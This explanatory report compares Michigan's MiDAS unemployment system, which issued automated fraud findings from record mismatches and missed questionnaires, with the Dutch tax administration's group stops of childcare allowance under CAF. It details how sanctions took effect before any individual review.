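# False fraud findings in Michigan's MiDAS system and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal: sanctions first, review later

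## What were the two benefit schemes, and how can a decision be checked before or after it takes effect?

During the 2010s, a public authority in the US state of Michigan and another in the Netherlands wrongly treated tens of thousands of people as benefit cheats. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment benefits agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a computer system that often issued fraud findings without any person deciding the case. The agency then collected penalties based on these findings. The state wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

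The Dutch affair concerned childcare allowance and lasted longer. The Benefits office (Toeslagen), the part of the Dutch tax administration that paid and reclaimed the allowance, stopped payments to parents it suspected and demanded that they repay whole years of allowance, sometimes over a missing signature. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a committee that questioned ministers and senior officials under oath, is the fullest official account of the political side. The Dutch decisions were only partly automated. A self-learning model selected applications that looked likely to be incorrect, and staff then checked them by hand. In the anti-fraud investigations, officials stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents without first assessing each parent.

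In both places the sanction usually took effect before anyone had properly examined the individual case.

### Unemployment insurance in Michigan

Unemployment insurance in the United States is a joint federal and state programme. Each state runs its own scheme under federal guidelines and sets its own conditions, benefit amounts and time limits, according to a fact sheet from HHS, the federal health department. The benefit is generally a percentage of what the worker earned over a recent 52-week period.

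Employers fund unemployment insurance through two taxes. The federal tax is 6 percent of the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly wages, but according to the U.S. Department of Labor, employers who pay their state unemployment tax on time can claim a credit of up to 5.4 percent. The full credit reduces the federal tax to at most $42 per worker. The Congressional Research Service (2026) estimates that state taxes raised $43.7 billion in the 2025 fiscal year and the federal tax raised $7.2 billion. State taxes paid for regular benefits, and the federal tax paid for running the system. Nationally, the average benefit was $464 a week and the average claim lasted 15.4 weeks, so a typical claim came to a little over $7,000.

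The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) runs the state's unemployment benefit scheme, which covers people who lose their work through no fault of their own. Once a claim is approved, the claimant must certify by answering a set of questions about each week before being paid for it. The important questions, listed in Michigan Legal Help's claimant guide *Getting Unemployment Benefits*, are whether the person was able and available to work full time, whether they were looking for work, and whether they had any earnings, holiday pay, severance pay or similar income. For many years claimants certified every two weeks. Since the UIA launched a new system in November 2026, they certify weekly and, as Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, must complete three work-search activities a week.

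Claimants can easily make mistakes when reporting earnings because they must report income in the week they earn it, even if the employer has not yet paid them. A reporting week runs from Sunday to Saturday, so someone who works a shift on Friday and waits for payday to report it gives the right amount for the wrong week. Employers also send wage figures to the UIA, and Michigan Legal Help warns that the UIA may decide a claimant has committed fraud if the two sets of figures do not match. A claimant who fails to answer a request for information within ten days may also lose benefits and face a fraud charge.

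### Overpayment and fraud

An overpayment is a benefit paid to someone who was not entitled to it, whatever the reason. The claimant may have lied or put a figure in the wrong box, or the agency may have made the mistake. Fraud is narrower. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *General Penalty Provisions, Including for Intentional Misrepresentation (Fraud)* (2012), a fact sheet from the year before MiDAS launched, describes it as knowingly making a false statement, or fraudulently failing to disclose a material fact, to increase benefits (or, for an employer, to reduce benefits or taxes). A fraud determination is the agency's official finding that a claimant committed fraud.

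Fraud requires intent, and wage records contain no evidence of intent. A gap between what a claimant and an employer reported can establish that the agency paid too much. To learn whether the claimant knowingly gave a false answer, someone has to look at the question the claimant saw, the answer and the explanation for it.

A worker found to have committed fraud owes several times as much as one who made an honest mistake. If each was overpaid $1,400, the amount in the fact sheet's example, the worker who made the mistake owes $1,400, while the other owes the $1,400 plus a penalty. Under the fact sheet's rule, the penalty on any amount over $500 is four times that amount, here $5,600, although its worked example uses only three times, $4,200. The agency also cancels the current claim, including any benefits left on it, and for the next four years the worker must pay off everything owed before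 drawing new benefits.

The UIA's more recent collection rules also treat people more harshly after a fraud finding. Interest of 1 percent a month starts a year after the decision becomes final if there was no intentional misrepresentation, and immediately if there was, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency. If the person is drawing unemployment benefits again, the agency keeps half of each week's payment to cover an ordinary overpayment and all of it after a fraud finding. Claimants can ask the agency to cancel an ordinary overpayment debt if repaying it would cause extraordinary hardship, but not if there has been a fraud finding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA notifies claimants collections will resume on overpayments* (2025).

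The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What is an overpayment?* lists further measures for people who do not repay. Two of them matter most for the MiDAS cases, and neither needs the debtor's cooperation. Garnishment takes a debt directly out of a person's wages, and a tax refund intercept takes it out of a tax refund before the taxpayer receives it.

The rules gave claimants some protection. According to the 2012 fact sheet, the UIA must first prove at a hearing that the party committed fraud, and only then does the party have to respond. But a case reaches a hearing only if someone contests it, and according to Michigan Legal Help, the agency must receive a claimant's protest within 30 days of the date the determination was mailed. Someone who never saw the letter would probably miss that deadline without knowing it existed.

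### Childcare allowance in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare allowance dates from 2005 and covers part of what working parents pay for childcare. The amount depends on the family's income, the hours of care and the hourly rate. Parents pay the rest, which is called the personal contribution. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment set the conditions, while the Benefits office, which answered to the Ministry of Finance, paid the money and recovered it where necessary.

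The office pays the allowance in advance because parents need the money when the childcare bills arrive. At that point nobody knows exactly what the family will earn that year or how many hours of care it will use, so the office pays on an estimate and settles the account after the year ends. If a mother expects to need 100 hours of care a month but uses only 80, she has to repay the part of the advance that covered the other 20 hours, even though she has done nothing wrong. A clawback, a demand for the return of benefits already paid, is therefore routine in this system and not a sign of fraud.

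That routine made harsh clawbacks harder to notice. Tamara van Ark, who became the state secretary responsible for childcare in October 2017, saw that there were a great many recovery proceedings, some for large sums. According to the Dutch House of Representatives committee, she took them to be a normal feature of a system that paid benefits in advance.

The settlement could come very late. Until 2011 the office had an inadequate computer system and could verify claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later, when the parents had long since spent the money on childcare. A paper by Professor Zijlstra, appended to the committee's report, shows what the case law required of parents. They needed an agreement with the childminder and the childminding agency, signed by all parties, that stated the hourly rate, the number of hours and the duration. They also had to show that they had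 paid the full costs on time. When the office revised an advance downwards, section 26 of the General Act on Means-Tested Benefits made the parent liable for the entire resulting debt. Officials and courts came to read these provisions as an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent lost the entire year's allowance over a small shortfall in proof or payment.

The law had no hardship clause, which would have allowed exceptions to the rules in extreme cases. The Council of State, which advises the government on bills and is also the highest court for such disputes, had recommended one in 2004. The cabinet declined, essentially because the office would have to handle so many benefits that exceptions would get in the way. Families on the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they generally faced the largest clawbacks too.

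The Dutch scheme had no exact counterpart to Michigan's fraud determination. The Benefits office could reclaim a full year's allowance without finding intent on the parent's part. Officials considered intent later, when a parent asked for an affordable repayment plan. If they thought it likely that the debt arose from intent or gross negligence (*opzet/grove schuld*), they refused the plan and required the full sum in 24 equal monthly instalments. Parents could therefore face many of the consequences of a fraud finding without ever receiving one.

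### Checks before and after a decision takes effect

Under prior approval, a person must examine a decision and accept it before it takes effect. For example, a caseworker might read the file and hear the claimant's explanation before a penalty notice goes out, but this counts as prior approval only if the caseworker is free to say no. Under retrospective review, the decision takes effect first and is checked later, through an appeal, a complaint, an audit or a lawsuit. The person affected bears the burden of the wait and often has to start the review themselves.

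Checking a claimant after payment is different from checking the authority's decision after it has stopped an allowance or begun to collect a penalty. Both schemes check claimants partly after payment, because they pay people who need money now and correct the amounts later. In 2013, after the media exposed a gang that had used fake addresses to draw housing and healthcare benefits, the Dutch government added more checks on applicants before payment. It did not introduce earlier checks on the benefits office's own decisions. Parents still had to object after the fact, and the Dutch House of Representatives committee found that the office handled objections slowly and without enough independence from the official who had made the first assessment.

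Discussions of automated systems more often classify oversight by the human's role. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human *out of the loop*, the system acts with nobody there to stop it.

These terms only partly match the distinction between prior approval and retrospective review. A human in the loop provides prior approval if they examine the case, but someone who only signs a list of names would be in the loop without providing it. A human on the loop could provide either kind of check. A supervisor who sees each fraud notice the day before it goes out can still prevent a mistake, whereas one who sees monthly totals can only find it later. If the human is out of the loop, only retrospective review is possible.

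MiDAS's auto-adjudication function took a case from the first flag to a fraud determination without a person deciding it, so humans were clearly out of the loop. Dutch officials were in the loop because they made the decisions. But when they stopped the allowances of a whole group, no one had examined each parent's case, and the decision against each parent had no more prior approval than one against a Michigan claimant. Judging the Dutch arrangement only by whether humans were in the loop makes it look much safer than it was.

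### Timeline

Detection delay is the time between the first wrong sanctions and when the authority recognises the pattern and stops it. Michigan's delay was close to two years, counting to the UIA's 2015 system changes. The Dutch delay was about ten years, counting from when the Benefits office adopted a strict reading of the law in 2009, or six, counting from the creation of CAF in 2013. CAF was the anti-fraud team that conducted group investigations of childcare agencies and the parents who used them. Its CAF 11 investigation, which appears in the table, was the first to draw wide attention.

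The Michigan dates up to 2024 mostly follow Carr, who also cites a January 2017 *Detroit Free Press* report on the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's (UIA) review of past fraud cases. MiDAS stayed in service long after the scandal. The UIA promised a successor by 2025 in *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022), and Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026) dates the full launch to 9 November 2026.

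| | Michigan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| First wrongful sanctions | October 2013: MiDAS enters use | 2009: Benefits office adopts the all-or-nothing rule<br>Summer 2013: tax administration sets up CAF |
| Shutdown or policy change | 2015: UIA changes the system | 2016: Benefits office changes how it stops allowances for groups<br>23 October 2019: Council of State abandons its all-or-nothing case law<br>25 December 2019: cabinet introduces proportionate payments |
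| Official admission | By January 2017: UIA is reviewing its past fraud findings | June 2019: state secretary accepts that the office wrongly treated CAF 11 parents as potential fraudsters<br>14 November 2019: government's advisory committee finds institutional bias in CAF 11 |
| Repair | January 2024: court approves a $20 million settlement<br>9 November 2026: new system, MiUI, replaces MiDAS | 24 December 2019: 280 of 287 CAF 11 parents have received compensation<br>2020: cabinet extends compensation to other parents<br>17 December 2020: parliamentary committee reports that the state has yet to put things right |

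## How did MiDAS turn a mismatch in records into a fraud penalty?

Michigan commissioned MiDAS while its unemployment scheme was deep in debt. After the 2008 financial crisis, the state's unemployment rate rose above 14 percent, and Michigan borrowed almost $4 billion from the federal government to keep paying claims. In March 2011, as Pluta reported in *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office*, the state's Auditor General estimated that the UIA had cost taxpayers about $260 million by missing overpayments and fraud. The agency had also gone more than three years without collecting fraud penalties, according to Carr. The UIA disputed some of the cases the auditor counted as fraud.

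The U.S. Department of Labor estimated that Michigan overpaid $266.4 million in unemployment benefits in 2009, or 7.2 percent of the benefits it paid that year. Fraud accounted for only about $25.9 million of that, according to the House Fiscal Agency, which analyses bills for Michigan's legislators. Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015) recounts that the state's chamber of commerce, which supported the new software, gave legislators a fraud figure more than five times as high.

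The UIA also wanted to "reduce the costs of operations" and included this aim in its 2010 request for bids, BridgeDetroit reported in 2020. The new system would replace a 30-year-old mainframe and let the agency cut more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff, according to Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018). After the launch, the number of people suspected of fraud rose to about five times the earlier average, while the agency had fewer people to examine their cases. Michigan's technology department promoted MiDAS as a system that could run efficiently without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016).

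### The contractors and their advice

In July 2011 the state awarded the main contract, worth $47 million, to FAST Enterprises, a Colorado software company. FAST adapted an off-the-shelf product, GenTax, to handle unemployment claims, fraud investigations and debt collection. SAS, a North Carolina software company, received $14 million for fraud detection software that would feed into MiDAS. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, received $18 million to manage the project and also advised the UIA on how to find more fraud.

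The fullest account of how the system worked comes from a lawsuit that five claimants brought in 2017 against the contractors and several UIA officials. The UIA wrote the rules and FAST turned them into code, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* of December 2020. The rules took the form of logic trees, which are fixed sets of if-then rules that lead from a claimant's answers, or failure to answer, to an outcome.

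CSG thought UIA staff were too lenient. It urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they considered the finding "too punitive on the claimant". It also suggested reducing the number of answers on the fraud questionnaire that led to a finding of no fraud, such as those about whether the overpayment resulted from a mistake.

But CSG proposed that an examiner review each decision MiDAS recommended. The examiner could accept a recommendation alone but would need a manager's approval to reject it. The UIA did not adopt this advice. Had it done so, a person would have reviewed each claimant's case before the decision took effect. The process would still have favored fraud findings, because they would have been easier to accept than to reject and CSG was also urging the agency to make its staff readier to find fraud.

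CSG helped the state draft the request for bids, which required a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and issue a decision when one or both parties had not replied. CSG also advised the UIA to emphasise to staff that they could find intentional misrepresentation even if the claimant never answered. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* of March 2021 describes this work. In it, Judge David Lawson refused to dismiss the claims against CSG, reasoning that the faulty decisions were a foreseeable result of its recommendations.

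Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former UIA director who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had repeatedly recommended against using the logic trees for fraud findings. He wanted such findings to rest on "competent material and substantial evidence". The agency kept the trees, but the district court could not tell from the record which director had received his advice.

### From flag to questionnaire

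The process usually began when MiDAS compared the employer's report with the claimant's and flagged the claim because they did not agree. The discrepancy could concern wages or why the job ended, since a worker who quits usually cannot draw benefits. Employers have a reason to contest claims because their taxes largely fund the scheme. Yet according to Steve Gray, a University of Michigan law professor who represented claimants, the system treated only the claimant as a possible fraudster when the two accounts differed (Michigan Public, *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess*, 2015).

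A discrepancy could arise even when neither side lied. A claimant named Martin was paid every two weeks, so she reported half of each paycheck as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she actually earned each week. The figures did not match, and MiDAS issued a fraud determination without human review. Martin had collected about $2,000 in benefits, and the state demanded $9,000, according to Northern Express.

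After flagging a claim, MiDAS automatically sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to answer, while those who used paper had 14. For electronic users, the UIA posted the form to their online account and sent an email asking them to check it.

The UIA had redesigned this form for MiDAS. Its older questionnaires gave claimants the facts behind the suspicion and left room for a written answer. In one from 2012, the UIA told Hyon Pak that his employer had supplied evidence of an overpayment, which would lead to a fraud finding, and he replied in his own words. The new form began with the statement that "a question of eligibility and/or qualification" had come up. It listed the penalties for intentional misrepresentation but gave no facts about what the claimant had supposedly misreported.

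CSG had recommended a clearer form, with a title showing that the inquiry concerned fraud, a statement in bold about the employer's evidence, and an estimate of the money at stake. The UIA left out all three. It also used multiple-choice answers, which MiDAS could process automatically, instead of written explanations.

The new form stated that if claimants did not respond, the agency would decide on the "available information", but not that this meant a finding of fraud.

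### How silence and certain answers became intent

When a claimant missed the deadline, the logic tree produced a default determination that the person had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency or concealed information. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that MiDAS contained no programming that could assess intent. Under its rules, the UIA used the missed deadline in place of that assessment.

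This was a poor substitute, because if the claimant said nothing, the UIA might have little more than the employer's account, which was not evidence of intent. In these cases, the UIA could have recorded an ordinary overpayment with no penalty and left the question of intent to an examiner.

Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit, had an innocent reason for not answering. She drew benefits from January to June 2013, and her former employer later told the UIA that she had quit voluntarily. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, which prompted MiDAS to post a questionnaire to her account and email her. Cahoo later admitted that she periodically deleted the UIA's emails and neglected its letters because she was no longer seeking benefits. A year later the UIA, using MiDAS, found that she had committed fraud because she had not replied. It charged her $7,095 for the overpayment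 and a $28,380 penalty. Her failure to reply in 2014 had no bearing on whether she had lied to the agency in 2013. Other claimants did not reply because the notices never reached them.

When claimants did answer, selecting certain multiple-choice options was enough for a finding of intentional fraud, even if they indicated on the same form that any false information was unintentional.

One such option was "I needed the money". Someone who had made an honest mistake on a claim might choose it because it was their true reason for seeking benefits, and could then be accused of fraud. The option was still in use in March 2020, according to court records and legislative testimony that BridgeDetroit examined, more than four years after the UIA switched off auto-adjudication. Another yes-or-no question asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits, according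 to the complaint summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions* (2018). Gray told Michigan Public that claimants had no real place to explain their situation and had to pick one of the answers offered.

### From determination to garnishment

MiDAS usually made its automated fraud determinations at night. Staff could also make them, but they followed the same logic trees. In either case, once a default fraud determination was in place, the system automatically issued three documents:

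- The first notice explained why the UIA believed it had overpaid, for example because the claimant had quit a job.
- The second notice announced the fraud finding and ended benefits on any active claim. Its explanation was that the claimant's actions "indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information".
- A list of overpayments demanded the money back, together with the penalty.

The two notices had the same title and form number, so a claimant could easily mistake one for a copy of the other. Gray said that where the old process would have produced one notice for a case, MiDAS might send five or six, and then a separate fraud notice for each.

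The claimant had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes over agency decisions. The UIA did not mention in the notices that a claimant with good cause could appeal late. Payments to anyone still drawing benefits had already stopped, so an appeal could only restore them.

If no appeal arrived in time, MiDAS automatically issued Form 1088, a letter demanding the overpaid benefits, the penalty and interest. A user who missed both deadlines could go from receiving a questionnaire to owing a collectable debt in about 40 days if electronic, or about 44 if on paper, plus any time the system took between steps.

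MiDAS then mailed monthly statements and, if the claimant did not pay, sent tax refund intercepts to the federal and state tax authorities. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the UIA turned to garnishment, which required action by its collections staff. They checked whether the person had fallen behind on payments, sent a warning letter and could negotiate a payment plan, but they had no role in checking whether the fraud finding was correct. Debra Singleton, who ran the collections unit, testified that her staff told callers with questions about a decision or an appeal to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers.

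Kristen Mendyk's case went through the whole sequence. The UIA issued three fraud determinations against her in November 2013 and January 2014, after she did not answer its questionnaires. By late February it was charging her $32,748. Between May 2014 and July 2016 it took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Mendyk later conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said this was a mistake. If so, she owed the overpayment but no penalty.

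### The penalty formula

The fourfold penalty applied only to overpayments of $500 or more. For smaller overpayments, the penalty was twice the amount overpaid. Claimants also had to repay the overpayment itself, so their total debt before interest was five times the overpayment at $500 or more and three times below that.

The amount a person owed therefore jumped at the threshold, from $1,497 on a $499 overpayment to $2,500 on a $500 overpayment. Charette reports that the fourfold rate was the highest in the country.

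The penalty was not always four times the full amount the UIA reclaimed. The agency demanded $6,222 in benefits and $740 in penalties from Michelle Davison, another of the five plaintiffs, which suggests that it attributed only a small part of her overpayment to fraud.

### Income spreading and the case of Khadija Cole

MiDAS created some of the discrepancies it detected. Using a method called income spreading, it divided a claimant's total wages for a three-month quarter by 13 weeks and treated the average as the person's income in every week. Someone who worked for only part of the quarter therefore appeared to have earned wages in weeks when they hadn't worked, and a truthful report of no income for those weeks looked false.

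The idea of income spreading came from CSG, which had advised the UIA to prorate earnings in a narrower set of cases, where the employer had not responded and the claimant had not given credible information. The five plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS spread income even when a claimant had truthfully reported having none. In his March 2021 opinion, Judge Lawson equated income spreading with "falsified evidence".

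Khadija Cole received benefits from March to June 2014. The UIA first suspected her of hiding holiday pay for one week in March, and MiDAS issued a fraud determination in October after she did not answer a questionnaire. On 12 February 2015, the system sent her a second questionnaire, about unreported wages. When she did not answer, it issued a second fraud determination on 26 February. Cole said she never received the emails, questionnaires or determinations, although the UIA's records show that someone frequently logged into her account.

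The notice for the second case listed wages of exactly $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June. A fixed salary could also produce identical weekly figures, but the district court accepted that the record contained evidence of income spreading. The calculation ran as follows:

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wages attributed to Cole over the quarter | 13 × $733.45 | $9,534.85 |
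| Overpayment | 13 × $362 | $4,706 |
| Penalty | 4 × $4,706 | $18,824 |
| Total debt | $4,706 + $18,824 | $23,530 |

The court's opinion gives the total as $24,530, but the overpayment and penalty it lists add up to $23,530, which is the figure to use. The opinion also understates Cahoo's total, giving $34,475 for two charges that add up to $35,475. The UIA ultimately assessed Cole $4,950 in overpaid benefits and $19,346 in penalties.

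Cole's case does not prove that she was innocent. In March 2017, while she was in bankruptcy, she admitted fraud in a settlement with the state and accepted a debt of $21,569.83. In return, the state agreed to treat the debt as settled once she paid $7,523.83. The admission is weak evidence of what she intended in 2014, because she was bankrupt and it let her settle the debt for about a third of the amount. Lawson held that the admission could reduce any damages she won but did not defeat her claim that the UIA had denied her a fair process.

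The error is clearer in the case of an information technology specialist whom Metro Times calls "Sue". She started a job on 14 February 2014, but MiDAS spread her first-quarter pay evenly over 13 weeks from the beginning of January, about six weeks before she started. The UIA then demanded that she repay about $2,200 in benefits and $9,000 in penalties. At the hearing, her lawyer showed the judge a spreadsheet of the error, and a representative of her employer confirmed that the firm had no record of her working before 14 February. The judge dismissed the fraud claim.

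The UIA treated mismatches that resulted from averaging pay as fraud. Martin had averaged her own pay over two weeks, while in Sue's case the agency did the averaging, over 13 weeks.

### Old claims and missing records

MiDAS searched old claims as well as new ones. Michigan law then gave the UIA six years to issue a fraud determination (legislators have since cut the limit to three), and the plaintiffs alleged that the system reviewed claims from that whole period. Some of the cases dated from 2007. Many of the people involved had long since found work and had no reason to check an unemployment account. Even those who saw the questionnaire had to recall details of a particular week several years earlier, without knowing which fact the agency doubted.

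The old claims also depended on data that the UIA had to transfer to MiDAS from its 30-year-old mainframe. A 2017 *Detroit Free Press* investigation, republished by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, drew on judges' decisions and internal reports and found strong signs that the transfer had gone wrong. In May 2014, CSG reported that staff had trouble with earnings cases from the old system because the source documents were "often no longer available". By September, the old cases took up a third of the agency's workload.

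Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, quit his job in August 2013 and reported this accurately to the UIA, which denied him benefits. MiDAS went into service two months later and produced a fraud finding against him anyway. At his hearing in April 2014, the agency's representative confirmed that Kester had reported the facts and conceded that he had committed no fraud. The judge blamed a "glitch" in the new system. Kester's report contained the information he had supposedly concealed, so MiDAS most likely did not have access to it.

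In another case, the changeover led the UIA to pay a claimant by mistake and then accuse him of fraud. Gregory Saltzman opened a new claim in October 2013 but did not register for work, which claimants must do before they can receive benefits. The system did not detect this, and the UIA paid him until February 2014. It later demanded the money back with penalties. A judge threw out the fraud finding, pointing out that failing to register does not improve anyone's chances of getting benefits. According to FOX 17, the Auditor General found the same pattern more widely, with MiDAS approving and paying benefits, then reversing its own approvals and generating fraud charges.

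MiDAS could also miss new documents. When claimants mailed or faxed a form, the UIA scanned it into a separate filing system called FileNet, which MiDAS could not read. Nathan Gazza of Marquette faxed a form to the agency, but MiDAS never processed the information in it. A judge reversed the fraud finding against him in January 2015. Because the logic tree treated a missing reply as proof of intent, a claimant could answer the questionnaire on time and still receive a fraud determination for failing to answer.

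The UIA never confirmed or denied that the data transfer had failed, and the *Free Press* could not establish which records it had affected. The faulty transfer may explain part of the 93 percent error rate the newspaper reported, but the logic trees could produce false findings even from complete records. Sue's employer had reported her quarterly pay correctly, and MiDAS created the error by dividing it by 13.

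## How did the Dutch tax administration turn suspicion into full repayment?

In the Netherlands, officials made the decisions that MiDAS often made in Michigan, under strong political pressure to find fraud. The pressure dated from the financial crisis. The coalition that took office in October 2010 promised to recover wrongly paid benefits "regardless of the level of fraud", while cutting the tax administration's budget. Frans Weekers, the new state secretary (junior minister) for finance, was responsible for the Benefits office. He later told the Dutch House of Representatives committee that childcare allowance was described in his handover file as a problem area, over budget and easy to abuse.

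### The Bulgarian fraud and the pressure for results

In the spring of 2013, Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that used fake addresses to collect benefits, a scheme that became known as the Bulgarian fraud. It did not involve childcare allowance, but the scandal led to a tougher line on all the benefits the office paid.

Peter Veld, the director general of the tax administration, set up an anti-fraud management team on 28 May. In its first report, the team wrote that the "innocent will suffer with the guilty". It added that the administration should prevent this as much as possible, but did not explain how. In June, Weekers visited the Benefits office and told staff that "enough is enough".

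The cabinet formed its own anti-fraud committee that month, chaired by Prime Minister Mark Rutte. The ministers wanted to fight fraud by every legal means, though that autumn they softened their letter to parliament to say that deliberate fraud and unintentional errors were not the same. The softer wording had little effect on the Benefits office. Rutte testified that the ministers never discussed CAF's cases, but conceded that their emphasis on fraud may have made officials feel they could cross boundaries.

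The office also had a financial reason to find errors. Under a plan known internally as the fraud business case, it received €25 million a year for extra checks, of which €16.5 million came from the Ministry of Social Affairs' childcare budget. It had to earn the money back every year by reducing incorrect benefit awards. Gerard Blankestijn, then head of the Benefits office, testified that the savings came from regular work such as rejecting incorrect applications, so the office could meet its target without catching any fraudsters.

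The office worked to this target until 2019. In late 2018 it moved staff from parents' objections to checks so that it could complete the business case. As a result, Blankestijn's successor had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the House of Representatives' report on a second parliamentary inquiry, concluded that such business cases encouraged officials to look for fraud "even where none existed". It also blamed members of parliament and journalists for driving the tougher policy.

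### How CAF made suspects of an agency's customers

On 13 August 2013, the anti-fraud management team created CAF, short for *Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators* (combined team for tackling facilitators). A facilitator was someone who organised fraud or made it possible for others. Weekers later said he had understood that CAF would go after criminal intermediaries.

CAF worked from tips, whereas the risk classification model selected individual applications for checking. In childcare cases, the tips could come from the municipal health service, which inspects childminders. CAF staff then visited the childminders or the agency. They could not stop an allowance themselves, but they could recommend action to the Benefits office, which often responded by checking all the agency's customers.

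An investigation of an agency ended up targeting its customers partly because of how parents paid for childminding. The parent received the allowance and paid the agency, which passed the money on to the childminder. The parent was legally responsible for the claim's accuracy, even if the agency had filled in the forms. The Benefits office could therefore reclaim the money from the parent without proving anything against the agency.

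The office had already done this to customers of De Appelbloesem, a childminding agency it investigated in 2009. The agency had offered "free" childcare, for which parents paid little or nothing themselves. In January 2011, the social affairs minister, Henk Kamp, told parliament that parents who felt deceived could hold the agency liable, although it had gone bankrupt six months earlier.

Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs went further and used parents to put pressure on agencies. A project proposed in February 2014 aimed to force poorly performing childminding agencies out of business, partly by stopping the allowances of parents whose records contained errors. This would cut off the agencies' income. Officials already knew that about 80 percent of the agencies had no timesheets, so they could expect to find errors almost everywhere. The proposal nevertheless described these parents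 as committing fraud. Lodewijk Asscher, the minister who approved it, later testified that he had not seen the recovery of payments as an instrument, let alone "almost as a weapon".

That same month, the anti-fraud management team evaluated CAF for the first time. Hans Blokpoel, the managing director of the tax administration, described a typical group of customers as 80 percent "bad" and 20 percent "good". He had no data for these figures, and told the Dutch House of Representatives committee he had meant them as a warning that innocent people would suffer. Veld accepted the group approach anyway. The team also decided that reasonable doubt would be enough to stop a benefit, where serious doubt had been required before.

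Even if the 80/20 assumption had been correct, the approach would have harmed many honest parents. In a group of 300, about 60 would have done nothing wrong, and the office could not tell which ones before it stopped their payments. CAF's weekly reports suggest that its staff did not expect to find many honest parents. The reports included the phrase "Licence to disturb", and case workers thought it unlikely that parents had acted in good faith.

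The management team agreed to tell politicians about the 80/20 dilemma. The item stayed on the team's action list for a long time and then disappeared, and the committee found no record of what happened to it. Weekers and Eric Wiebes, who succeeded him in February 2014, testified that they had not known about the group approach.

### CAF 11: the investigation

CAF 11, the investigation of a childminding agency called Dadim, began with old information. In 2011, the health service in the Rotterdam area reported that it had visited 31 of Dadim's childminders and judged 19 of them negatively. Most of its criticisms concerned the quality of care. For example, some childminders spoke too little Dutch or had safety assessments that did not match their homes. The health service also found that eight had stopped working without Dadim reporting it.

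CAF dated this inspection to early 2013 when it described the case in October 2013, according to *Factsheets over CAF 11* (2019), a set of internal government briefing papers. The CAF file did not include the health service's public reports, which were more favourable. In 2013 the service had complimented Dadim's owner on fixing earlier shortcomings and advised the municipality not to take enforcement action. In January 2013, a tax audit covering 2005 to 2011 had found that the agency owed the Benefits office just €1,976.

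In November 2013, tax inspectors made unannounced visits to 16 of Dadim's childminders, according to the briefing papers, or 20, according to *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, the National Ombudsman's report on the case (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017). Many of the childminders had missing or inconsistent timesheets. The inspectors advised the Benefits office to invite each parent to show their documents, so that it could judge each claim separately. The office stopped payments without doing this first.

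The office's enforcement management team decided on 10 April 2014 to stop the allowances of about 302 parents. An official who worked for both that team and CAF issued the order. According to the Dutch House of Representatives committee, the order form contained either no reasons or insufficient ones. Government reviewers later found nothing in the file to show whether an authorised official had approved the stop.

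| Date in 2014 | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Benefits office's enforcement management team | Decides to stop the allowances |
| 22 April | CAF inspector | Fills in the internal order to send letters and stop payments |
| 21 May | Two CAF inspectors | Visit Dadim and go through a sample of customer files |
| 16 June | Benefits office | Stops the first allowances |
| 9 July | Benefits office | Enters most of the stops in its system, effective 1 September |
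| 15 July | Benefits office | Tells parents they will receive no more allowance for 2014 |
| 21 July | Benefits office | Asks parents for proof |
| 21 August | Benefits office | Formally limits the allowance to January–August |
| 20 October | Benefits office | Tells parents they have no right to any allowance for 2014 |
| 21 November | Benefits office | Formally denies the allowance for the whole year |

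At Dadim, the inspectors copied documents from eight customers' files, and the reviewers later concluded that all eight justified further investigation. In three, the timesheets recorded care on dates that did not exist, including a 29 February. In another, the agency and parent had agreed on 130 hours a month, but the timesheets showed about 120. These discrepancies were a reason to question those parents, but they were not evidence about the hundreds of families whose files nobody had opened.

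The group was also only loosely connected to the agency. According to *Factsheets over CAF 11*, Dadim's owner sent the inspectors a customer list naming 182 parents in June 2014. Only 156 of them were in CAF's group of 302. Some of the others in the group were former customers. Five parents had links only to two other agencies under suspicion. Another 23 were included because their childcare was registered at Dadim's office address, where the owner also ran a nursery.

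Of the 302 parents, 235 were receiving an allowance when the office began stopping payments. The other 67 had received one earlier, and the office reclaimed it if they could not provide enough proof. The Ombudsman's report gives the number of families as 232. That figure came from the agency, and the Benefits office could neither confirm nor deny it.

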